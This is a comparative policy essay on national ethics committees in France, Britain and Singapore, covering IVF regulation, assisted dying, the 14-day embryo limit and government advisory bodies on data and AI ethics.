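The first French baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in February 1982. President François Mitterrand founded the CCNE by a decree of 23 February 1983, which later legislation has replaced, according to *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique* (2002), a legal note from AP-HP, the Paris public hospitals. The CCNE's *Rapport d’activité* for 2023 and 2024 links the founding to that birth and to a national conference on research policy. Opening the committee in December 1983, Mitterrand said that science often moves faster than people do. He wanted the committee to help citizens looking for guidance, researchers who felt alone with the consequences of their work, and public authorities that needed advice.

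The French government was preparing for a dispute it expected over embryos and fertility clinics, a calmer concern than the American one, since France had no equivalent of Tuskegee. National pride also played a part, at least later. The CCNE still describes France as the first country with a national ethics committee for the life sciences and health, which is true only if one excludes temporary bodies such as the American commission of 1974.

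The committee now has a president and 45 unpaid members. Five come from the main "philosophical and spiritual families", which include both religions and secular traditions. Another 19, including members of parliament and senior judges, are chosen for their competence and interest in ethics, and 15 come from research and health care. Parliament added six seats in 2021 for patients' groups, family associations and similar organisations. Members serve three years, renewable once, and do not have to justify the views they take to whoever proposed them.

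The President of the Republic, the speakers of both chambers, ministers, universities, public research bodies and some foundations can refer questions to the CCNE. It can also take up questions on its own initiative, including ones that citizens send in. This matters because a government can otherwise keep an advisory body quiet by never asking it anything.

Parliament first wrote the CCNE into statute in 1994. The committee's independence is less secure than its own account suggests. It dates its status as an independent public institution from 2017, but *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés. Actualités de l'année 2024* (Debaets, Palma-Amalric and Schmitz) classes it among the bodies that call themselves independent but are not on the 2017 law's list of France's independent authorities. The President of the Republic chooses the CCNE's president after parliamentary committees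 give an opinion, as one in the Assemblée nationale did in 2021 before Emmanuel Macron reappointed the immunologist Jean-François Delfraissy.

The French government has never been required to respond to the CCNE, whereas Congress required a government response to its first two commissions. Since April 2024, the health minister has had to obtain the committee's reasoned opinion before restricting visits to hospitals and care homes in an emergency, but can then ignore it without giving reasons. The committee may publish the opinion, which would let the public see whether the minister followed it.

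### What parliament took in 1994

France passed its first general bioethics laws in July 1994, and two early opinions show how unevenly the CCNE influenced them.

In October 1984 the committee advised against surrogacy. France's highest civil court held surrogacy agreements unlawful in 1991, and the 1994 legislation made them all void, a rule that still stands. Parliament was confirming a position that judges had already reached through their own reasoning. The committee's opinion came first and probably helped to form the consensus, but nothing shows that the law would have been different without it.

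The CCNE and parliament disagreed about embryo research. In 1986 the CCNE accepted some research on embryos left over from fertility treatment, under conditions. Parliament banned experiments on embryos, except for exceptional studies that did the embryo no harm. As in the United States, embryos were the subject on which elected politicians were least willing to defer to experts. But the French committee survived the disagreement and kept returning to the subject until parliament relaxed the ban.

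### Assisted dying

In 2013 most members of the CCNE opposed legalising assisted dying. Opinion 139, published in September 2022, reversed that position and found an ethical way to allow it under strict conditions, for adults with a serious and incurable illness, suffering that treatment could not relieve, and a prognosis of death in the "medium term". Eight members published a reservation. On the day the opinion came out, Macron announced a citizens' convention. The following spring its members, who were drawn by lot, came out in favour of a change. The CCNE and a network of regional ethics centres held more than 600 public debates on assisted dying in 2023 and 2024.

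The government's bill of April 2024 adopted the opinion's criterion of a medium-term prognosis. That bill lapsed when Macron dissolved the National Assembly in June, and members of parliament started again with their own bill. They dropped the criterion after the national health authority concluded that doctors could not define it reliably. The final text instead requires a serious and incurable illness in an advanced phase.

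After the Senate rejected the assisted dying bill three times, the Assembly adopted it on 15 July 2026 by 291 votes to 241, according to Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026). A patient must ask a doctor, who consults a panel of professionals, gives a reasoned decision and allows the patient at least two days to reflect. Health workers may refuse to take part. LCP's *Aide à mourir* reported that the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, referred the law to the Constitutional Council himself. The Council upheld it on 14 August with reservations on how to interpret it, according to RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026). RTL's *Fin de vie* (2026) had explained in July that the law would not take effect immediately.

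The CCNE calls its opinion the starting point of the national debate. It was certainly an early step, and the government borrowed its criterion, which clearly puts the opinion on the second rung of the ladder. Whether it reached the third is less clear. Macron was already moving in this direction, having promised a citizens' convention during his 2022 campaign, before the opinion appeared. But another refusal from the committee would have given the Senate a strong argument, and the bill would have failed if 25 of the members who voted for it had voted against it. The opinion can't reach the top rung, because the president who announced the convention wanted the law.

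### The consultation before each bioethics law

The CCNE's most distinctive power is procedural. A law of July 2011 requires a public debate, called the Estates General of Bioethics, before any government reform on ethical questions in biology, medicine or health. The committee organises the debate after consulting the relevant parliamentary committees, then writes a report for parliament's office for science and technology, which evaluates it. Since 2021 the committee has also had to hold public debates every year, even when no reform is planned.

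The 2026 round included 330 events with about 20,000 participants, 118 national hearings and seminars with more than 1,000 experts, according to the CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026*. A panel of 30 citizens drawn by lot gave its own opinion on genetic tests and on appropriate care. The committee published a summary of the debates in June. In December it issued Opinion 153, which it hopes will be a "compass" for the next bioethics law.

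Those numbers measure activity, and the 20,000 people who attended chose to do so, which means they are not a representative sample of the French public. The procedure still gives the CCNE a regular place in the legislative calendar, which American commissions lacked. The committee frames the debate, reports what people said and then adds its own conclusions shortly before ministers draft a bill. Critics can reasonably object that the same committee runs the consultation and then argues for its own position, even if it publishes the two documents separately.

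Parliament can bypass the requirement. In 2013 it eased the ban on embryo research without holding an Estates General, and the Constitutional Council upheld the law because the requirement was set by an ordinary statute, which a later one can override.

The committee's clearest effect may be delay. François Hollande's government had suggested opening fertility treatment to lesbian couples, but in 2013 it decided to wait for the CCNE's opinion. The committee did not endorse the change until June 2017, a month after Hollande had left office. Parliament changed the law in 2021, after the Estates General of 2018, and the CCNE lists its 2017 opinion among those with an "undeniable" impact. The four-year wait counts as constraint by the definition used here, but it also suited a government that had just faced mass protests over same-sex marriage and wanted to avoid more.

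### How the form spread in Europe

Other European states founded national committees over the next two decades.

| Country | Founded | Notable difference from the French design |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1985 | Representatives of the parties in parliament sit as members, alongside experts |
| Denmark | 1987 | Founded by statute, with a parliamentary committee choosing about half the members |
| Italy | 1990 | Attached to the prime minister's office |
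| Portugal | 1990 | Founded by statute from the start |
| Belgium | 1993 | Rests on an agreement between the federal and community governments, with seats balanced by language and outlook |
| Germany | 2001 | Replaced under a 2007 law by a council half of whose members parliament proposes |

The dates fit imitation of France and a shared response to IVF equally well. The committees' designs suggest local adaptation. Sweden gave seats to its political parties, and Belgium divided its committee as it divides most public bodies. A government copying only for prestige probably would not have made these changes.

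Deliberate promotion is easier to document from 1992, when the European Conference of National Ethics Committees began work under the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation whose membership extends well beyond the European Union. Gefenas and Lukaseviciene (2017), in *International Capacity‐Building Initiatives for National Bioethics Committees*, describe how the conference helped countries that wanted a committee to set one up and run it, arranged exchanges of experience, built a European database, carried out joint studies, held meetings and encouraged public debate. The first four committees in the table predate the conference, so its work cannot explain their creation. It probably had most influence on states that were then leaving communist rule and had new health laws to write.

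The Conference last met in 2007. A forum sponsored by the European Commission took over its work but admits only national ethics committees from EU member states, so Albania, Georgia, Moldova, Serbia, Ukraine and others lost their regular European meeting place. These were among the states that could most use practical help. The French committee also promoted national ethics committees outside Europe, and in 1996 it organised their first global summit with its American counterpart.

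Gefenas and Lukaseviciene also compared committees in the older EU members with those in the 13 countries that joined from 2004 onwards. They searched a UNESCO database and the websites of the bodies in the Commission's forum. Every committee in the older members published full information about its structure and work. Some committees in the newer members had no website, and only a few offered anything in English.

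The newer committees often reviewed research on human subjects, which most of the older ones did not. Slovenia's committee reviewed most of the country's biomedical research, Lithuania's reviewed studies carried out at several centres, and Latvia's examined some projects on the human genome. Because they could send back research protocols, these less visible committees may have constrained more people than the famous advisory ones.

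Gefenas and Lukaseviciene concede that reviewing research arguably departs from the advisory model that international programmes promote. They suggest that it could also make a committee more secure in small countries with little money for bioethics. Gefenas has headed the Lithuanian committee and may be inclined to favour its design, but the argument is sound. A ministry can neglect a committee that only advises, but hospitals and drug companies will soon complain if nobody approves their trials. The comparison is obviously limited, because a committee's website shows how it presents itself but little about how well it works.

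### Copying the committee for digital technology

In July 2019 the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, commissioned a pilot committee on digital ethics, known as the CNPEN. It started work that December under the CCNE's authority, with 27 members, according to the CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions* (2022). Philippe first asked it to examine driverless vehicles, chatbots and AI in medical diagnosis. He also asked it to help prepare its own continuation, so the pilot was hardly a test of whether to keep it. Claude Kirchner, a computer scientist, directed the committee. Several members, including Kirchner and Delfraissy, also sat on the CCNE, and the pilot worked much as the CCNE did, through monthly plenary meetings and working groups.

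In March 2023, at the CCNE's fortieth anniversary, Macron announced that he wanted the digital ethics work to become permanent. Decree 2024-463 of 23 May 2024 created the National Consultative Committee on Digital Ethics (CCNEN). It is attached to the prime minister, according to the founding text quoted in Kirchner's *Libertés de penser et de s'exprimer* (2025). The evidence of copying is very direct, from the committee's name to its referral rights.

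| | CCNE | Digital committee (CCNEN) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute since 1994 | Decree |
| Members besides the president | 45, including a deputy and a senator | 20, with no seats for parliament |
| Referral | President, ministers, speakers of parliament, universities and others, or its own initiative | President, ministers, universities and others, or its own initiative |
| Budget | About €1.15 million in 2023, shared | Drawn from the CCNE's |
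| Opinions | 146 by the end of 2024 | Nine from the pilot, then one in April 2026 |
| Fixed role in lawmaking | Organises the debate before bioethics reforms | None |

The CCNEN's press release *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024) lists two judges, ten people chosen for their competence, six researchers and two representatives of civil society. Ministers propose seven of the ten chosen for competence. Unlike the bioethics committee, the digital committee has no reserved places for religions or philosophical traditions. It also has no members of parliament, who are the people most likely to carry its advice into legislation.

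The pilot had modest means. In 2023 the CCNE had €602,846 for staff and €550,018 for running costs, and its budget has also had to cover the digital work since 2021. The pilot had two offices, help from the CCNE's secretariat and, from September 2022, one full-time writer on a temporary contract. After the decree, the CCNE (2024) promised the pilot's successor administrative, technical and logistical support. Sharing resources was cheap and sensible, but it left the new committee dependent on the CCNE.

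The committee's founding press release presented France as the first nation to have such a body, but the committee was slow to start work. The CCNEN (2025) announced in February 2025 that Kirchner would be its president and that its members would be named soon. The Premier ministre's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination* (2025) named them seven months later. The pilot committee had adopted its last opinion, on virtual worlds, in February 2024. Neither the pilot nor its successor issued another for more than two years, during which Paris hosted a world summit on AI. The next opinion, on neurotechnologies, came out in April 2026 and was issued jointly with the CCNE (2026).

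This pattern of a proud launch followed by neglect is what one would expect of a body founded for prestige. When its members finally took up their posts, the CCNEN (2025) said it was created to meet a need to strengthen French and European "sovereignty" in ethics, science and technology. Yet France also went through three prime ministers between the decree and the appointments, and a government struggling to survive can neglect even things it cares about. The pilot also addressed serious questions about who is responsible for a driverless car or a wrong diagnosis.

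### Whether the influence came too

The best test is the pilot's Opinion 7, on generative AI. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, asked for it in February 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and received it by the end of June. The committee made 22 recommendations. It wanted the law to require watermarks on generative AI output, and leaned towards treating foundation models, the large general models that other products are built on, as "high-risk" under the EU's planned AI Act.

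That November, with Barrot still the minister, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The final Act placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models without classing the models as high-risk, so the French committee had little influence even on the compromise. The Act does require providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form, but many others had asked for that too.

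The committee adopted Opinion 8, on facial and behavioural recognition, in November 2023, too late to influence parliament's decision six months earlier to authorise algorithmic video surveillance for the Paris Olympics. In the CCNE's activity report, Kirchner credits the opinion with helping people to step back and analyse the security measures. For Opinion 7, he cites the many talks that members gave and its inclusion in a report by the National Academy of Medicine. In the same activity report, Delfraissy describes the older committee's impact by naming changes in the law.

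Even on AI, the parent committee, the CCNE, did better than its digital offshoot. In its Opinion 129 of 2018, it called for human supervision of digital technology in care and for telling patients in advance when AI is involved, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le CCNE se méfie de l'intelligence artificielle* reported. The 2021 bioethics law requires health professionals who use a machine-learning device to make sure the patient knows. Others had asked for this too, and the CCNE had generally preferred soft guidance to enforceable rights. But its advice was part of a review that was bound to end in a bill. The digital committee has no such review to contribute to, and the EU now writes most of the binding rules on AI.

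The digital committee also has rivals, which the CCNE did not have in 1983. A 2016 law gave the data protection authority, the CNIL, its own mandate on digital ethics, which it exercises through public debates such as *Évènement air 2026*. The Council for AI and Digital Technology (CIANum), which succeeded an older digital council in 2025, also advises the government on AI. In November 2026, the president's office received CIANum's *Protéger sans empêcher*, a report on the harms of generative AI by a commission that the council's staff supported. Two of the commission's members, Serena Villata and Célia Zolynski, had helped write the pilot committee's opinion on virtual worlds.

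The digital committee may need more time. The CCNE had existed for eleven years when the first bioethics laws were passed, and until then it too had only a decree as its legal basis. Counting from its pilot, the digital committee will reach eleven years at the end of 2030.

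## United Kingdom: the embryology regulator and the data ethics centre

In response to in vitro fertilisation, Britain appointed a temporary advisory committee in July 1982 and France founded a permanent one in February 1983. The British committee wrote one report and closed, and Parliament later used that report to create a regulator that can shut a clinic. For artificial intelligence, British ministers chose an advisory centre inside a government department. They announced it in 2017, and by 2025 it no longer existed.

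### The Warnock inquiry

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in Oldham in 1978. The law and the medical profession did little to regulate IVF at the time, according to *The Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology*, an encyclopedia article on the inquiry. In 1982 the health secretary, Norman Fowler, invited the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee. *Infertility*, a chapter of a biography of her, says that she hesitated because the role would bring publicity, but that the moral questions increasingly gripped her.

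The committee reported in July 1984 with 63 recommendations. Progress Educational Trust's *How did we get here* lists the three that the fertility specialist Peter Braude considers most important. They were that the law should give embryos some protection, that Parliament should legislate instead of relying on guidance, and that a statutory body should license and monitor both fertility treatment and embryo research. Braude also finds the report "light on patients".

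The committee proposed a ban on keeping live embryos in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee wanted a limit that anyone could check by counting days. Three members dissented because they wanted no embryo research at all.

The American Ethics Advisory Board had already set the same limit in 1979, as one of its conditions for funding IVF research. Warnock's committee may not have copied it, because the committee had its own scientific reasons, which came largely from one of its members, the embryologist Anne McLaren.

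### How the limit binds a laboratory

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 put the committee's main proposals into law. It created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which has licensed clinics and laboratories since 1991. The 1990 Act prohibits certain activities without a licence, according to the official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*.

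An embryologist who wants to study why some embryos stop growing in their second week cannot start until she has a research licence. The licence names the laboratory, the project and a "person responsible", who answers for what happens there. She must show that the work serves one of the purposes listed in the law and that it requires human embryos. The Authority has outside scientists review the project, sends inspectors to the laboratory and, if satisfied, grants a licence for up to three years.

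A licensed researcher also has to keep records of every embryo, and inspectors can compare them with what is in the incubators. If they found an embryo aged 15 days, the Authority could revoke the licence, which would also stop the project's lawful research. A fertility clinic that loses its treatment licence loses its income, so clinics have good reason to satisfy inspectors even on matters that nobody would prosecute.

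Keeping an embryo without a licence carries up to two years in prison, and keeping one past the 14-day limit carries up to ten. Time in the freezer does not count towards the limit. The Authority can't grant exceptions, because Parliament wrote the limit into the Act. In 2024 the Authority recommended extending it to 28 days, but only Parliament can do that.

For 25 years the 14-day limit made little practical difference, since nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much longer than a week. In 2016 a team in Cambridge kept some alive until the thirteenth day and ended the experiment there. A team in New York, where British law does not apply, stopped at about the same point because scientists in many countries had adopted the limit as a professional rule. That puts the rule on at least the third rung of the ladder.

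The people the embryology regulator constrains mostly speak well of it. Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock*, written partly by a clinical embryologist, credits the Act with protecting embryologists' "ability to do what they do without censure". Horsey (2017), in *Warnock Report (1984)*, describes the regulation that followed as permissive. Some countries with no such regulator ban embryo research outright, so British researchers have probably gained more freedom from the licensing system than they have lost to it.

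### What turned the advice into law

Warnock's committee was advisory, and the government had no duty to respond to it. Horsey counts two laws that resulted from its report, and they took very different routes.

Parliament acted first, and quickly, on surrogacy. In January 1985 Kim Cotton, who had carried a baby for another couple through a commercial agency, gave birth in London, and newspapers covered the birth heavily for days. Public alarm led Parliament to ban commercial surrogacy agencies by July, as the committee had recommended.

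Parliament took six years to legislate on embryo research, and for a while alarm seemed likely to lead to a ban. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to prohibit research on embryos. The bill ran out of parliamentary time, but it showed scientists that Parliament was willing to end their work. Strict regulation of the kind Warnock proposed had become the best result they could hope for. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority, which inspected clinics and applied the 14-day limit. Parliament therefore had a working example when it came to debate a statutory regulator. Researchers and patients also founded a campaign group, Progress, from which the Progress Educational Trust later grew.

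Ministers were reluctant to make a matter of conscience into government policy. They held a second consultation in 1986 and published proposals in 1987. Eventually they introduced a bill with two alternative clauses, one allowing research and one banning it, and let members vote as they liked. In April 1990 the Commons chose research by 364 votes to 193. Days earlier, a London team had reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested for inherited disease, which gave supporters a benefit they could point to.

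In an interview excerpted by BioEdge, a bioethics news site, Warnock later said that the 14-day limit was "the only reason" her proposals got through Parliament. She was attached to the idea, and the threat of a ban, the voluntary authority and the free vote must have mattered too. But a member uneasy about embryo research could more easily vote for it knowing there was a fixed limit and a prison sentence for breaking it.

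### A centre to lead the world

In the November 2017 budget, the Chancellor promised money for a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Royal Society, the British Academy and a Commons committee had all called for such a body, so the idea did not begin as a marketing exercise. In June 2018 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published a consultation paper, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, which listed real concerns, including job applicants rejected without explanation and automated tools that could worsen inequality in criminal justice.

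It also presented the Centre as part of an industrial strategy that included a deal worth up to £0.95 billion for the AI sector. It argued that a visible commitment to ethics could make Britain "one of the most attractive locations in the world" for data businesses to invest in, and warned that too much regulation would stifle innovation. The Centre would not regulate anything, because Britain already had regulators for the sectors concerned.

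In November the government published its response to the consultation, also titled *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018). In the foreword the Secretary of State, Jeremy Wright, called the Centre "the first body of its kind to be established anywhere in the world". Germany had appointed a temporary Data Ethics Commission a few months before, and France would make a similar claim for its digital committee in 2024. Under its terms of reference, the Centre had to consider Britain's attractiveness to investors when giving advice. During the consultation, some businesses had complained that the plans put too much weight on ethics, while charities and academics had worried that a body with close links to industry could not challenge it.

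In June the department had promised to give the Centre a statutory basis "as soon as possible", which it called critical to the Centre's independence. By November it was promising to do so at "the earliest appropriate opportunity", subject to approvals and parliamentary time. The minister Margot James told the Commons that the Centre would in due course be "totally independent of the Government", and that only then could it become the world's leading authority (*Parliamentary Debate*).

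The legislation never came, and the Centre remained an advisory committee of the department, staffed by civil servants. Its chair had to agree each year's work with the Secretary of State. The government promised to respond to substantive recommendations within six months. This promise resembles the duty to respond that Congress imposed in 1974, but no law required ministers or their successors to keep it.

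### How the Centre ended

In September 2021 ministers changed the Centre's role and the membership of its board. Their statement, the UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), described the Centre as helping the government to deliver its National Data Strategy, and the opening did not mention leading a global debate. The board last met on 5 September 2023, according to minutes published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023), and closed four days later.

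The government made no announcement at the time. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, broke the story later that month. The Next Web's *UK quietly dismisses independent AI advisory board, alarming tech sector* (2023) added that officials had updated the board's web page without alerting its subscribers. Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023) reproduces a parliamentary answer from October in which Viscount Camrose, a minister, said that the members' fixed terms had ended and that the Centre would draw on a broader pool of expertise. The end of those terms does not explain why ministers appointed no successors. That November the government hosted a world summit on AI safety and launched what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

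The Centre itself lasted a little longer. On 6 February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The department chose the new name, which left out "ethics", to highlight the unit's work on tools that help organisations adopt AI responsibly. The unit had about 33 full-time staff that spring, and in January 2025 the department began to divide the unit's work among other teams.

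The minister Ian Murray has since given two accounts of this division that do not quite match. On 20 October 2025, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Innovation* (2025), he said that the unit's public sector work had joined the Government Digital Service, its work on checking commercial AI systems had gone to a unit for AI opportunities, and its research on public attitudes had gone to a team for digital inclusion. A day later, in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025), he said that the unit had been disbanded and that the Digital Service did nothing directly equivalent.

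In July 2026 the government abolished the department too. AI policy went to the Cabinet Office (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026), and other ministries took over the department's remaining work. Some of the Centre's projects continue, but no British body now has its original task of advising the government on the ethics of data and AI as a whole.

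### The review of bias and the transparency standard

The Centre's strongest claim to have changed anything starts with its review of bias in algorithmic decisions, which the government commissioned in 2018. Edwina Dunn credits the Centre's early reviews with shaping the government's thinking on the subject in *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board* (2023), but she chaired that board and so is not a neutral judge.

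The review came out in November 2020, three months after a major British scandal over an algorithm. With exams cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator had used a statistical model to adjust the grades teachers proposed. The model favoured private schools. Students protested, and the government dropped the model within days. Roger Taylor chaired both the Centre and the exam regulator.

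The review recommended a mandatory duty of transparency for public bodies whose algorithms significantly influence significant decisions about individuals. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard followed in November 2021. It is a template, which the Centre helped to write, for public bodies to describe what a tool does, what data it uses, how staff oversee it and what the risks are. The government publishes the completed records online. But the standard was voluntary, and few bodies used it. By March 2024 there were seven records, and only eight of 32 organisations told the National Audit Office that they always or usually complied, according to Computer Weekly.

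In February 2024, on the day it renamed the Centre, the government announced that the standard would become mandatory for central departments. Departments began to take part in March, and the detailed policy on which tools were covered appeared that December, so sources give different dates for the change. The duty applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public.

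Records were still slow to appear. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) found only 33 in January 2025 and told the department to report on compliance within six months. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for the rollout, explains in Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that agreement in a meeting does not make teams submit records, so her staff had to work through departments in stages. There were 59 records by May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) counted 125 the following April, and Das and Guha's *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) found 133 that summer.

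The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified as of March that year. This claim excludes their arm's-length bodies (agencies that work at some distance from ministers) and relies on departments to find and report their own tools. The British register is clearly incomplete. Das and Guha compared it with 135 British entries in a separate European list and could match only six, though they warn that differences in naming and definitions may hide some matches.

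*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) points out that nobody outside a department checks what it writes, and that the department faces no consequences if it writes nothing. One of the paper's examples is a tool that two police forces were developing to grade the risk of domestic abuse. The tool's record, published in 2022, listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before the tool went into use. By 2025 the forces had put the project on hold, but nobody had updated the record, so readers could learn this only from other sources.

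The most disputed record concerns a model that the Department for Work and Pensions has used since 2021 to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The model flags risky requests and an official then decides. Campaigners had asked for years to see how it worked, but when the record appeared, the department had withheld information from 17 of its fields, saying it could help fraudsters. Someone refused information under the Freedom of Information Act can appeal. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the standard has no such route, so departments risk "marking their own homework". According to a decision by the ICO, the information regulator, the department also responded to an information request by citing its duty to publish a record under the standard as grounds for withholding information in the meantime.

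The department agreed to retrain the model after its own fairness analysis found that the model flagged foreign nationals and older claimants too readily. Campaigners had pressed for that analysis, which the department published separately in July 2025. There is no sign that the transparency record led to the retraining.

The Centre's advice therefore reached the second rung of the ladder and probably the third, because departments now publish information they used to keep to themselves. It is hard to say how much of this change the Centre caused, because the exam scandal and parliamentary committees also put pressure on departments to be more open. None of these sources identifies a tool that a department changed or abandoned because it had to publish a record.

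### Alarm or form

One explanation for the difference between the two cases is that the Warnock inquiry responded to public worry about embryos, while the Centre was meant partly to attract investment. The exam scandal does not fit this explanation well. In August 2020 Britain had an angry public, an identifiable harm and an ethics body already working on the subject, but it got only a voluntary template. France does not fit well either, because its government had the same worries about IVF as Britain's but founded a committee that only gives advice.

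Powell's bill made scientists want an embryo regulator because it seriously threatened them with something worse. By contrast, no bill in Parliament came close to banning algorithms from public decisions, so departments and technology companies had no reason to ask for a strict law as protection.

The other explanation is legal form, and the American precedent supports it. The 14-day limit had no effect in the United States, where it was a condition for funding that never came, but in Britain, where it became law, it stopped an experiment in Cambridge. A basis in statute alone would not have given the Centre the HFEA's power, which comes from the fact that clinics cannot work without its permission. The department had suggested that a statutory Centre might gain the power to demand information, but it would still have been an adviser, like the American AI committee that Congress created by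 law and the government leaves idle.

Ministers also had a reasonable argument for not giving the Centre that kind of power. In 1984 no regulator was responsible for embryos, and embryo research took place in a few laboratories that inspectors could visit. Algorithms are used everywhere, and by 2018 Britain already had a data protection regulator that could fine companies. Licensing every algorithm in government would have been far harder than licensing every IVF clinic, though ministers could have required licences for the few tools used to decide who gets a benefit or whom the police watch.

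Each body's form seems to explain what it could stop better than its origin does, though origin helps explain how the HFEA got its form. Form also affected how easily ministers could get rid of each body. In 2010 a new government tried to abolish the HFEA and give its work to other regulators. To do so, it had to take powers in an Act of Parliament and hold a public consultation. Most respondents objected, and the government gave up in 2013. To close the Centre's board, ministers only had to let the members' terms run out.

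## Singapore and China: ethics review and scientific reputation

British ministers founded their data ethics centre partly to attract investment, and it never gained binding power. Singapore's government had a similar reason for founding a bioethics committee in 2000, but within four years some of its advice had become criminal law. China approved a national ethics committee in 2019, after an experiment on human embryos had embarrassed it abroad, and the country now requires ethics review for much of its AI research. If governments that want to improve their reputation usually create bodies without binding power, Singapore and China are exceptions that need explaining.

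### A committee for a new industry

In June 2000, Singapore's government launched a drive to build a biomedical industry. It set up a council to fund biomedical research that October, and in December the Cabinet appointed the Bioethics Advisory Committee, according to the committee's timeline, *2000 to 2009*. The government wanted to make Singapore a "global hub", Beh (2004) wrote in *Singapore’s Biomedical Sciences Strategy*. The country already had a National Medical Ethics Committee, which wrote guidelines for hospitals. The new committee dealt with research and was close to the people promoting it. Its 11 members included the head of the new funding council, and reporters with questions about its first big report had to contact the press office of A*STAR, the state research agency.

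The committee advised the ministers responsible for the life sciences. Tony Tan, the deputy prime minister, chaired the ministerial committee that oversaw the industry drive and explained the government's response to the report. In *Speech by Dr Tony Tan Keng Yam* (2002), he said that he expected biomedicine to become "another pillar of the Singapore economy" and that the Cabinet had wanted both growth and strong safeguards. He defended the committee's advice on embryos partly by pointing out that it matched British and American policy.

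Later statements were more direct about reputation. The first aim listed in the Singapore Ministry of Health's *Public Consultation on the Human Biomedical Research Bill* (2014) is to "further strengthen the international standing of Singapore’s research community", and protecting research participants comes further down. In *Human Biomedical Research Bill Second Reading*, Lam (2015), the minister who took that bill through Parliament, recalled a 1990s HIV trial in which African patients in the control group received only a placebo, while American patients received an existing treatment. He argued that Singapore should avoid such research to safeguard its "reputation as a world-class biomedical research centre".

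The ministers may well have cared about patients too. When the committee began, Singapore had no robust system of ethics review for research on people, according to the Bioethics Advisory Committee's *Ethics Guidelines for Human Biomedical Research* (2015). In April 2003 the National Neuroscience Institute dismissed its director after a panel of doctors found serious ethical breaches in a S$10 million study of patients with Parkinson's disease and epilepsy. Webster's *Singapore* (2003) described the affair as the first major hurdle for the country's hub ambitions. Ministers therefore had reason to prevent another scandal both for patients' sake and for the sake of those ambitions, and the evidence doesn't show which mattered more to them.

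### From advice to criminal law

The committee published its first report, on stem cells and cloning, in June 2002. It had sent a consultation paper to 39 religious and professional groups and received 25 written replies. The Bioethics Advisory Committee (2002) recommended a complete ban on implanting a cloned embryo in a womb. It recommended allowing scientists to take stem cells from embryos less than 14 days old and, in exceptional cases, to create embryos for research. Catholic and Protestant groups objected because they believe an embryo is a human being from conception. The government accepted the recommendations within four weeks.

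In November 2003 Singapore's health ministry published a broad draft bill on biomedical research, which drew about 320 responses. It then decided to proceed in stages, starting with reproductive cloning as the most pressing issue, according to the ministry's *MOH Seeks Public Consultation* (2004).

Mondaq, a legal news site, reported that Singapore had adapted its cloning law from an Australian Act of 2002. At the time, Australia also banned cloning embryos for research, but Singapore left out that ban, which allowed the research that its committee had accepted and its industry wanted. This choice suggests that the government cared about more than looking respectable.

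The law has been in force since October 2004. Under Singapore Statutes Online's *Human Cloning and Other Prohibited Practices Act 2004* (2004), anyone who implants a cloned embryo, grows an embryo outside the body for more than 14 days, or trades in eggs, sperm or embryos faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to S$100,000. Officials can search a laboratory without a warrant. While preparing the bill, the government cut the maximum sentence to five years after scientists complained, then restored it to ten under public pressure, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Singapore bans reproductive cloning*.

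The wider law, the Human Biomedical Research Act, followed eleven years later, in 2015. Under the Act, a hospital that wants to test a new treatment for memory loss, for example, must notify the health ministry and appoint an American-style institutional review board to review the researcher's plan. The hospital must also supervise the study and report any serious harm patients suffer. The ministry does not review ordinary projects itself, but it can inspect the hospital and order a study to stop.

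*A New Framework for Self-Regulation* (Labude, 2016) emphasises how much this leaves to research institutions, which choose the boards that review their own work. Lam answered that the institution is responsible for what goes wrong, even if its board approved the study, so it has good reason to choose a competent board. He also rejected a single national board, because it would know less about each hospital and might respond more slowly.

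Parliament passed the Act in August 2015, but most of its research rules took effect only in November 2017, and its rules for tissue banks in 2019. Together the two laws cover much of what the committee proposed, with some important exceptions.

| Committee's advice | What the law did |
|---|---|
| Ban reproductive cloning (2002) | Banned it in 2004 |
| Limit the use of embryos to the first 14 days (2002) | Made growing an embryo for longer a crime in 2004 |
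| Create a statutory body, with members of the public, to license stem cell research (2002) | Created no such body, but has required the ministry's approval for the most sensitive research since 2017 |
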